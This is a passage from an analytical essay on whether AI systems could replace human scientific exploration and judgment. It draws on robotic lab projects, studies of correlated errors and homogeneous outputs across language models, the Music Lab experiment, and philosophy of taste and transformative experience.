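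The human reviewers were good judges partly because they had spent months on the same questions. People without that experience might miss errors in a convincing paper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated AI safety research, where many tasks are hard to supervise, could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a system was safe. If people stopped doing such research themselves, they might also lose the ability to judge it.

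### Who did what

The division of work differs between the projects:

| Project | Set the goal | Proposed the trials | Ran the trials | Judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers yeast | People | Pattern-finding software and language models | Robots, with some help from people | Software, from measurements of growth and chemicals |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5 | Robots, with people preparing and loading materials | Instruments, from the amount of protein, and a cost formula |
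| AutoDNA | People | AI agents | Robots, with people restocking them | A comparison of the recovered and original data |
| PoLARIS | People | An algorithm | Automated equipment | Instruments, from the light the crystals gave off |
| Anthropic's agents | People | AI agents | Computers | Tests that people chose |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | AI agents | Computers | Authors of the original papers |

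These projects support the weak form of the replacement claim for proposing and running trials. In the four laboratories, people no longer had to think of each mixture or measure each sample. The case for replacing human judges is strong only where people decided in advance which measurement would count as success. People set the goal in all six projects (second column), so none of them supports the strong form.

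### Choosing a question worth asking

Many of the researchers involved expect people to keep choosing the research questions. Ross King, the senior author of the yeast study, says in The Brighter Side News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them* that human scientists "remain essential for defining research priorities". Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty makes a similar point in WNYC's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*. But they are describing how their laboratories work today, which doesn't prove that AI systems can't learn to choose the questions.

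Choosing the next experiment for a given goal also overlaps with choosing what to study, though Asharq Al-Awsat distinguishes between the two. The Chalmers system ranked 1,933 hypotheses, each a small research question. A system with a broader goal, such as making yeast more useful to industry, would have to choose between whole lines of research.

One way to teach AI systems this skill would be to train a model to predict how interesting scientists would find a proposed question, using records of what they have valued, such as citations or reviewers' scores. This would be a reward model like the one for recipes, and it would copy human interest instead of replacing it. It could help reject thousands of dull proposals, but it would have trouble recognising a question that nobody had yet learned to value. In 1990, a model trained on biologists' interests would probably have ranked the odd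 repeated sequences in bacterial DNA very low, although research on them later led to CRISPR gene editing.

Scientists' judgments are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees reviewed the same submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Even a model that perfectly predicted what the reviewers agreed on would therefore explain only about half of the variation in their scores.

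Kirgis and colleagues' experiment gives a little evidence that AI systems may be better at recognising poor research than at improving it. The agents' built-in reviewer accepted none of their drafts. If such a reviewer were reliable, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train better research agents. But the agents never wrote a good paper, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

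An AI system could also learn which questions are worth asking by tracking what their answers lead to. If an odd question about phosphate led to a cheaper protein three experiments later, the system could give the question credit, even if no scientist had found it interesting. It might eventually choose questions better than people do. The system would then replace human judgment about how to make protein cheaper, but cheaper protein matters because people want medicines and other products made from it.

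Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that future systems should choose experiments that provide as much information as possible. This is sensible once people have decided what they want information about. Otherwise, a laboratory could spend years collecting large amounts of information that nobody wants, such as the exact position of every cell in every flask.

A prediction of what scientists care about can go out of date. After a new disease appears, a question about an obscure virus may suddenly become urgent. An AI system could learn about the outbreak from medical data and infer that people now want an answer. But if it misjudged what mattered most to them, such as preventing deaths or keeping schools open, it would have to learn of the mistake from them.

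### A shrinking human share

Optimists can reply that today's division of labour is temporary because people are doing less and less of the work. Brunnsåker and colleagues think that better robots could take over their remaining manual tasks and that agents might eventually do the safety reviews. Before running their experiment, Kirgis's team surveyed colleagues in AI research and policy. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in an endless series of technical errors. This didn't happen, so experts can underestimate what agents are able to do.

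Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of Claude, not counting the computers that trained the models, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. In an early trial, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the improved model came close to the released model's scores on the ten problems they studied. They caution that these scores don't measure the model's overall safety.

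Figures like these show that people can do a smaller share of the work, but not that their remaining share is unnecessary. An architect may spend far fewer hours on a house than the builders do, but the builders still can't start without a plan. A better test is to remove the human contribution and see whether the results get worse. Chen and colleagues did this by letting agents choose their own research direction, and the results were just as good. The same test is hard to imagine for people's choice of what the agents should improve, because without that choice there would be no agreed way to judge the results.

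### Waiting for the experiment

Even if AI systems could do everything else, they would still have to wait for physical trials. AlphaGo Zero played about 1.6 million games a day during its three days of training, while the Ginkgo laboratory tested about 200 mixtures a day. Most of those mixtures had to sit at 30°C for 20 hours before anyone knew how well they worked. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that algorithms can already suggest hypotheses and recipes faster than laboratories can test them.

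A simple formula shows how much faster thinking can help. Suppose waiting takes up a fraction $w$ of each round of experiments, and AI makes everything else $k$ times faster. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/k}.$$

If a round of experiments takes 40 hours and 20 of them are spent waiting, an AI system that does the other 20 hours of work ten times faster than people makes the whole round only about 1.8 times faster. Even a system that did that work instantly would only double the speed.

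Robots can partly get around this limit by running many independent trials at once, as they did with 78 mixtures on a plate. This doesn't help when each trial depends on the result of the last, so ten such trials with 20 hours of waiting in each take at least 200 hours. PoLARIS was much faster because an experiment in its droplets took about six minutes, but a study of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years.

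Slow experiments limit how soon AI systems can replace people, because a system that learns from its own trials gets fewer results to learn from in a year. They aren't a reason to think people will always be needed, since the same delays affect human scientists. As long as robotic laboratories are scarce, scientists working by hand can test ideas that the robots don't have time for.

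## Whether many AI explorers are as independent as many people

A robotic laboratory can make up for slow experiments by testing 78 mixtures at once, but researchers learn little if the mixtures are nearly the same. Explorers likewise find less when they all try similar things. AI systems may soon try far more things than people do, because developers can run thousands of copies of a system, but what the AI systems find also depends on how independent they are of one another.

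### What a shared source costs

Suppose $n$ cooks, human or AI, each estimate the best oven temperature for a new kind of bread, and someone averages their answers. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation between any two cooks' errors is $r$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The error of the average then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

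If the errors were unrelated, $m$ cooks would bring the variance down to $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent cooks that the group is worth:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

A thousand cooks whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about two independent cooks, and at 0.05 they count as about twenty. Adding more cooks hardly helps, because averaging cancels the errors that differ between cooks but leaves the ones they share. As the number of cooks grows, the equivalent number of independent cooks, $m$, levels off at $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation, so even a million cooks at 0.5 count as about two.

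Searching differs from estimating because one success is enough. If 100 independent explorers each have a 1% chance of finding an answer, the probability that at least one finds it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If all 100 do the same thing, the probability is 1%.

Copies of a language model fall in between, because they choose their words partly at random. If a model has a 2% chance per attempt on half of all problems and would never think of the right approach to the other half, its average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts solve only 43% of the problems. With 1,000 attempts, explorers who had an independent 1% chance on every problem would solve nearly all of them, while the copies would solve only half.

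Verification can catch some of the errors that AI systems share. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof however many systems accept it, and two copies of a model that run yeast experiments in separate flasks get separate measurements. But a checker can't supply an approach that nobody proposed, and both copies may leave the same chemical out of their experiments.

### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to about 12,000 harder ones. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models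 from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

Comparing models with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Faulty answer keys may also inflate the number of shared errors, because two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error when the key is wrong. This would happen most often with accurate models.

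These agreement rates can't go into the formula for $m$, but another part of the study measured something closer to what the formula requires. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. At that level, 20 models are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. This probably understates their independence, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, all 20 models look too generous at once.

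They also simulated 20 firms that each pick a model at random and interview the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable. But if the firms were laboratories and the applicants were research ideas, a fifth of the ideas would never be tried, even though 20 laboratories had considered them.

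### Similar answers to open questions

Explorers often face questions that, unlike multiple-choice questions, have many good answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 such questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each question from each of 25 models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82 on average. Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

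Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question are bound to be similar, since they share a topic and a format. A score of 0.8 is therefore less alarming than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. They used another language model to sort the original answers by their central idea, and even answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the answers were sorted. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity.

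Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than similarity scores do. Time was compared to a river in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. The newer models also compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier, a calligrapher and many other things, but most of the rarer comparisons appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing human habits faithfully. Neither study has human answers to compare with the models'. But Kim and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that language models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

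### AI systems left to themselves

Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected a program that draws pictures from text to one that describes pictures, and let them take turns. Fortune (2026) reports that the results quickly converged on a few stock themes, such as atmospheric cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. This happened regardless of how varied the starting descriptions were or how much randomness the researchers allowed. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar loop in which each picture closely resembled the previous one from the second round on. That result shows a loop settling down, but not whether different loops settle on the same thing.

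These loops are a poor model of exploration, even though they involve only AI systems, because neither program was set up to look for anything new and nothing from outside could correct them. A chain of people who took turns drawing and describing pictures would presumably drift towards familiar ones too.

A better test has a human record to compare against. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures from 2008 to about 2016. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked the most promising, and the site produced 15 variations on it. After some generations, the visitor published a picture, which other visitors could use as a starting point. Nobody set a goal. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can look at pictures.

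After 2,000 sessions, the AI's collection scored 0.614 on a measure of how widely the pictures differ in appearance, compared with 0.681 for the human collection and 0.612 for random choice. The AI's pictures were more recognisable than the random ones, but they included dozens of near-copies of the same few foxes and fishbones. The AI also kept returning to the same starting points. It scored 0.235 on a measure of how evenly the family tree of pictures branches, while people scored 0.363. Even when people and the AI reached the same subject, they took different routes. One human line went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while the AI reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

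A more capable model doesn't necessarily do better at this. The successor, Gemini 3 Pro, produced a worse collection because it fixated more on perfecting particular pictures. However, Earle and colleagues chose their measures to capture what they liked about the human pictures, which may favour people somewhat.

### Scientists who use AI

All the studies so far look at AI systems working without people. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied people who use AI. They identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But a sample of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than a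 sample of other papers.

Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science, but the comparison doesn't support that claim. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, and they could have narrowed the range of topics science covers only if their authors would otherwise have studied something more unusual. These scientists also publish more, so they may even cover more topics overall. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data predate language models.

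Their explanation for the narrower focus is that AI papers cluster where there is plenty of data. Popularity and funding explain almost none of the pattern. Papers that build on the same AI paper also cite one another 22% less than papers that build on other work, and papers that don't cite one another are sometimes nearly duplicates. The researchers may not have copied one another. They did similar work because they were drawn to the same data sets, so explorers can lose their independence without any contact.

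### One system in place of many

Explorers who start out independent may lose that independence when they pool their findings. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a separate model from the one about knowledge collapse. Each person starts with one observation of the truth, which has an independent error, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of people they listen to. Everyone eventually agrees on a single value. The best estimate would be the plain average of all the original observations, but people with many listeners get too much weight.

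Giving some people too much weight makes the final belief less informative, just as correlated errors do. If the final belief gives person $i$ the weight $w_i$, it is as informative as $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ independent observations. If one of 101 people gets half the weight and the other 100 share the rest equally, that is about four observations.

The model includes an AI system that averages people's current beliefs, with weights that depend on whose writing is in its training data. Everyone takes some account of this average. If the system retrains slowly, some weights improve the outcome across a wide range of societies. If it retrains too fast, no weights do so reliably, because the system keeps learning from beliefs it just influenced.

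Several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improve learning in every case the model covers. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. For example, if one system learns from fishermen about fishing and another learns from farmers about farming, the two groups' mistakes stay separate, whereas a single system connects them. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, and learning on other topics may improve. It also covers only how observations spread, since the AI makes none of its own. But thousands of AI explorers that send their results to one shared AI model and get their next ideas from it would be in a similar position to people who learn from a single global system.

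### Making AI explorers differ

The simplest way to try to make models' answers more varied is to add randomness. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, a method meant to let a model choose less likely words without becoming incoherent, and 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence about randomness in general, because people who rated min-p sampling's output hadn't found it more varied.

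In the Picbreeder experiment, replacing a quarter of the AI's choices with random ones raised the visual score from 0.614 to 0.638, though the pictures became less sharp. Replacing more than a quarter made the pictures less recognisable. The family tree became only slightly more balanced, because the AI still favoured certain starting points. Randomness gives an explorer more variations on what it was already doing, which is like giving it extra attempts at the half of the problems it could already solve.

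Changing the instructions can add more variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics and reworded the request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the best wordings, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, leaving aside answers they couldn't classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance.

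Earle and colleagues gave their Picbreeder agents distinct personalities. Ten personalities made the pictures slightly less varied in appearance, because each agent kept to its own kind of picture. One agent, whose personality favored terracotta red, filled the collection with reddish rectangles. With 1,000 personalities, an agent rarely found pictures that suited its preferences and had to work with what others had left. The collection then scored 0.665 for visual variety and slightly above the human collection for variety of subject. However, 10–20% of it consisted of grey, flickering patterns that depicted nothing, and these seem to have raised the score. A language model also wrote all 1,000 personalities, so even they had a common source.

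Kim and colleagues' results show that using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Specialisation may help more. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best solutions to climate change and found that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of answers. This fits the theorem about local systems. Specialisation would probably help most if the specialists also had different laboratories and instruments, because each would then learn things that the others had no way of knowing.

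### What makes a discovery interesting

Another remedy is to reward AI systems for novelty itself. Researchers call a search open-ended if it has no final goal and is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things, as biological evolution and human culture have done. Such a search can't rely on novelty alone. A kitchen robot could learn to move a cup one centimetre to the left, then two, then three, and every task would be new. The flickering patterns in Picbreeder were also new. Researchers also need a way to identify which new things are interesting, and no one has a formula for that.

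*OMNI* (2023) uses language models to judge which tasks are interesting and choose what an AI agent should learn next. The models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they capture some of what people find interesting. A later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also generates the tasks. It writes the code for a new task, looks up the most similar tasks in its archive, and uses a model to judge whether the new one is surprising or worthwhile in comparison. If so, the task is added to the archive and can be used to generate others.

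Using a model to decide which tasks are interesting is a sensible way to avoid a million cup-moving tasks. But like a model trained on scientists' interests, it copies people's sense of what is worth exploring. If thousands of agents use the same model, they share its blind spots, and no experiment will reveal their shared errors in choosing what to explore.

A model may also be a poor guide where people's interests differ. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with AI judges' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when several answers were about equally good. A search that relied on such a judge could favour one of several ideas that people like equally and drop the others.

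### People copy one another too

An optimist can reply that human explorers were never independent. Professional Go players followed the same opening traditions for centuries before a program departed from them. In the model of Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, people end up with a single shared belief even without an AI. On this view, AI systems only have to be as independent as real people, who follow fashions and schools of thought.

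The reply is fair, but the available comparisons still favour people. Picbreeder's visitors copied one another constantly, because the site invited them to build on each other's pictures, yet they spread out more than the AI did under its standard settings. No figure for $r$ compares people and AI systems on the same task, so nobody can say how many AI explorers would match a hundred human ones.

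Greater accuracy can also make up for a lack of independence. Suppose 1,000 AI systems have errors that correlate at 0.5, and ten people have errors unrelated to the AI systems' or to one another's. If everyone is equally accurate, the AI systems count as two independent people, and adding the ten people raises the total to 12. If an AI system's typical error is a fifth of a person's, each independent AI estimate is worth 25 human ones. The AI systems then count as 50 people, and adding the ten people raises the total only to 60.

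In a search, accuracy on familiar problems doesn't compensate in this way. In the earlier example, the AI copies could solve half of the problems, but no number of extra copies would solve the rest. Ten people who each had an independent 1% chance of solving any given problem would solve about a tenth of that remaining half. A better model would leave fewer problems for people to solve, but only if it were better at proposing unfamiliar approaches.

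People keep this advantage only if they don't get their ideas from the same models. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write metaphors as a human baseline for their study. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and left them out.

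## Tastes and lived experience, where people's responses settle the answer

Developers may one day build AI explorers as varied as people. Even then, people's responses would still seem to settle some questions, such as whether a new dish tastes good.

### Facts about how people respond

An engineer can find out how strong a new alloy is by pulling a sample until it breaks. The force required doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so every engineer in the world could be wrong about it. But if nearly everyone who eats a new soup enjoys it, it makes little sense to say they are all wrong about how it tastes.

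Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because of how suitable people respond to it under suitable conditions. On this view, a soup is delicious to a group of people if suitable members of the group would enjoy it under suitable conditions. Someone with a heavy cold is not a suitable taster, and a soup can be delicious to adults but not to toddlers. Because the definition depends on how people would respond, a soup can be delicious before anyone has tasted it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. So response-dependence alone doesn't show that anybody has to taste the soup, only that a prediction about whether it is delicious has to be right about how people would respond.

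The classic discussion of how such a standard could work is David Hume's eighteenth-century essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume compares beauty with colour. We take an object's true colour to be the one a healthy eye sees in daylight, and we don't ask a man with a fever to judge flavours. He thinks beauty likewise belongs to people's feelings, although some qualities in objects are naturally suited to producing them.

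Hume thinks some people have better taste than others, partly because they notice what others miss. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men sample a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. People laugh at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of the best critics, who need good sense, delicate feelings, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

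A chemical sensor could also have detected the leather and iron, but it couldn't establish that these traces make wine worse, because that is a fact about the people who drink it. An AI system could have some of the qualifications on Hume's list, since it can compare more poems than any critic has time to read. But for Hume, such comparison matters because it refines a critic's feelings, and those refined feelings set the standard. Relying on experts reduces the number of people whose responses count, but the standard still consists of human responses.

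### The argument from novelty

The case for human trials can be put in two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a new dish or song pleases people depends on how they respond to it.
2. Records of past responses don't settle how people will respond to something new.
3. So someone has to try it.

The second premise also applies outside taste, because records of old alloys don't settle the strength of a new one. Taste differs in who can take part in the trial, since a machine can test a new alloy by breaking it, but people have to eat a new soup to find out whether they like it.

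How much the second premise matters depends on how well a model can predict people's responses. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95% of the dishes people will love and 95% of those they won't. A restaurant that adds slightly more salt to a familiar soup could reasonably trust it and skip the tasting. But suppose the restaurant has 1,000 new ideas, of which people would love ten. With the same accuracy, the model will recommend about 59 dishes, and people will love only nine or ten of them. Tasters would have over 900 fewer dishes to try, but without any tasters, five out of six new dishes on the menu would be disappointing.

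This example assumes that the model is as accurate about new dishes as about old ones. To check that, its developers have to compare its predictions with the responses of people who have eaten the new dishes. Only human trials can show how well real models predict people's responses, even if the models turn out to be very accurate.

Hume's view of taste gives some support to the idea that AI experiments could replace human exploration here. He thought the principles of taste were lasting and nearly the same in everyone. He noted that people in Paris and London still admired Homer two thousand years after the Athenians and Romans had, while one philosophical system after another had gone out of fashion. If the principles of taste are this stable, a model might learn them from old works and apply them to new ones.

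However, Hume thought that the rules of art only summarise what has pleased people so far. Critics blamed the Italian poet Ariosto for his improbable stories and his mixture of serious and comic styles. Hume believed that readers enjoyed Ariosto in spite of these features. But he wrote that if readers did enjoy the features themselves, then the features weren't faults and the critics' rules were wrong, however unexpected the pleasure. Hume also required critics to read the work they were judging, and to read it more than once, because some works please at first but soon become tiresome. By that standard, one tasting may not settle whether a dish is good.

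### The same songs in eight different worlds

The argument so far has left out that people often choose what others have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured the effect of this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands, and 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, used it in two successive experiments. Participants could play any song, had to rate it from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

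In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so a song's quality couldn't explain why it did well in one world and badly in another.

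Salganik and colleagues found that seeing other people's choices made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. The first experiment showed the songs in random order, and the second listed them by popularity in the eight worlds.

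| | People who chose independently | The eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Songs listed by popularity | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The successful songs also varied from world to world. The songs most popular among people choosing independently rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

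Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, asked how well someone could predict a song's share of downloads in one of these worlds. Compared with guessing that all 48 songs would get the same share, knowing what people chose independently reduced the error by only 16% in the second experiment and by 38% in a third, which had 2,930 older and more international participants. Results from a world in one experiment were almost useless for predicting a world in the other. They reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the reverse.

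Music Lab shows that which songs people try depends heavily on others, but it gives weaker evidence that others affect how much people enjoy a song once they are listening to it. When the site listed songs by popularity, people had almost a 50% chance of playing the top song and only about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle. Their ratings changed much less, averaging 3.31 stars in the eight worlds and 3.22 among people who chose independently. Part of this small difference may exist because people in the worlds played more of the songs that most listeners liked anyway.

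This distinction matters for the argument from novelty. A model might predict quite well whether a listener will enjoy a song, but Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs and the listeners couldn't remove all of the uncertainty about which songs become hits. A human trial doesn't remove it either, since a song's success in one world is a poor guide to its success in the next. People's choices partly create the result that a forecaster is trying to predict. They also make past data less reliable as evidence of taste, because a model trained on the downloads from one world would learn some of that world's accidents as if they were preferences.

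### What Mary could predict

A defender of the strong replacement claim might reply that the second premise holds only because we know so little about people, and that with enough knowledge an AI system could predict how they would respond to a dish before anyone had cooked it. A thought experiment shows that this reply is partly right but incomplete.

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact, including everything about the brain, from lectures on a black-and-white screen (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*). She knows exactly how light from the sky leads someone to say that the sky is blue. One day she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. It seems obvious that she learns what it is like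 to see them.

Before she left, Mary could have predicted what people would say about a new shade of paint. With the same knowledge of taste, she could presumably have predicted whether they would enjoy a new soup. The second premise is therefore true of the records people actually have, but not of all possible knowledge. If an AI system ever knew as much as Mary, it could tell whether people would like the soup without anyone tasting it. No existing system knows nearly that much, so for now the limit is practical.

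Knowledge of what it is like to see colour, which Mary lacked in her room, is harder to replace. Jackson concluded from her case that the physical facts can't be all the facts, a view he later gave up. David Lewis replied in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary gains an ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, but doesn't learn a new fact. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) raises the objection that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowledge of facts, but suggests that Lewis could answer it.

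Whether Mary gains a fact or an ability, her lectures couldn't give it to her, so that dispute matters little for the replacement claim. Lewis gives a similar example in a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, won't know what it tastes like until they taste it, unless the same experience, or counterfeit traces of it, are produced in them by some other means. A future brain implant might teach people what Vegemite is like without any Vegemite, but the change would still have to take place in them. An AI system can't give them that knowledge by tasting Vegemite on their behalf and describing it.

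Social learning therefore cannot provide this kind of knowledge, however good the teacher is. This usually matters little, because people can live well without knowing what Vegemite tastes like. It matters more when they are deciding whether to adopt a way of life they have never tried.

### Choices nobody can assess from the inside

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes what they care about most. Having a first child usually does both, while tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, does only the first. Other people may say that durian smells like dead rats or that everyone either loves or hates it, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* explains that you can't learn from such reports what tasting it is like or how much you will value the experience.

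Paul (2019) illustrates the problem with an invitation to become a vampire. You can learn as much about vampires as any human can and still not know what being one is like. Her argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out in detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. People usually make a big decision by asking how likely each outcome is and how good it would be.
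2. How good an outcome would be for them depends largely on what it would be like to live it.
3. With a transformative experience, they can't know this beforehand.
4. The experience may also change their preferences, so the person who lives with the result may judge it by different standards from the person who chose it.
5. So they can't assess the choice by imagining themselves living with it.

Several philosophers reply that people can sensibly decide whether to have an experience without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems reasonable to look. Richard Pettigrew suggests a similar approach to preferences. If most new parents were happy with their choice, a couple could take that into account even if they couldn't imagine feeling the same way.

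Paul answers that someone who decides like this isn't choosing on the basis of what the life would be like for them, and that an authentic choice has to rest on values they have assigned themselves. This seems to describe correctly what is missing, but it doesn't show that the decision is bad. A patient can sensibly accept a treatment that has helped nearly everyone like them without being able to imagine how they will feel afterwards.

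If the objection succeeds, fewer people have to decide without guidance, but some still do. All the evidence about the mystery box comes from people who looked inside, and the first person to look had none. The same is true of the first parents to raise children under new social conditions, or the first people to receive an implant that gives them a new sense. An AI system can collect thousands of their reports and find the ones most relevant to a particular person, but people have to live through these experiences before there are any reports to collect.

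A few pioneers may not be enough either. Sarah Moss points out that a statistic is a poor guide for people who belong to an exceptional group. In an example like hers, half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one, or hasn't decided, can't assume her own chance is 50%. People may not know which of their traits matter, so they need reports from many different kinds of people. Reports also go out of date, so what parents said about raising children in 1950 may be of little use to parents now.

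### Who has to think of the trial

As with Silver and Sutton's cake, these arguments support the claim that people need to undergo some trials and judge the results, but not that people need to propose the trials. None of the Music Lab listeners wrote the songs, and a program can count the downloads and compute the averages as long as people choose what to download.

If AI systems proposed every trial, though, people couldn't respond to options the systems missed. A restaurant might serve 500 dishes designed by an AI system and find that its customers liked all of them. Their answers wouldn't show whether they would have preferred a dish the system never proposed.

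Unlike an alloy's strength, which doesn't increase with repeated testing, people's liking for a food may grow if they eat it for twenty years. Hume thought that practice changes people's feelings about art, so that someone who knows great works will find a crude ballad harsh. Whoever chooses what people try therefore has some influence over the responses that later count as the ground truth. If an AI system offered everyone mild soups, people might come to prefer them, and its predictions that people like mild soups would become more accurate. The system would seem to know people's tastes increasingly well, even though it had partly produced them.

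Human institutions do this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Jennifer Morton that elite universities can give students who never meant to defend the elite an interest in doing so. Those students then help shape the policies that determine which experiences others can have. The danger would be greater if millions of people took suggestions from the same AI system, because fewer of them would develop different tastes that could show what the rest were missing.

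Besides discoveries, people might lose part of their choice about how to live. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that there is a moral duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience to find out who they will become. A suggestion isn't interference if the person can refuse it. But someone who only considers ways of life that an AI system suggests has given up part of that choice, even if every suggestion turns out well.

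In Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet appreciate what they hope to appreciate, and only gradually comes to understand what they were after. An AI system could recommend the bottles, as a good teacher would, and leave the aspiration to the learner. If it also chose the aspiration, the person might develop excellent taste in wine without ever having asked whether wine was worth the effort.

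### AI systems with tastes of their own

The AI systems in these examples have only predicted what people would enjoy. People disagree about whether any AI system enjoys anything itself, but if one did, and it liked a new song, it would have discovered something first-hand about its own taste. That would also be evidence about people's tastes, but only to the extent that the system's taste resembled theirs.

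People's tastes differ a good deal. The preferences of the younger and older groups in the second and third Music Lab experiments had a correlation of 0.37, which means that one group's preferences account for only about 14% of the variation in the other's. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of younger listeners, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of older ones. Hume considered some differences of this kind blameless, such as a reader preferring the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty.

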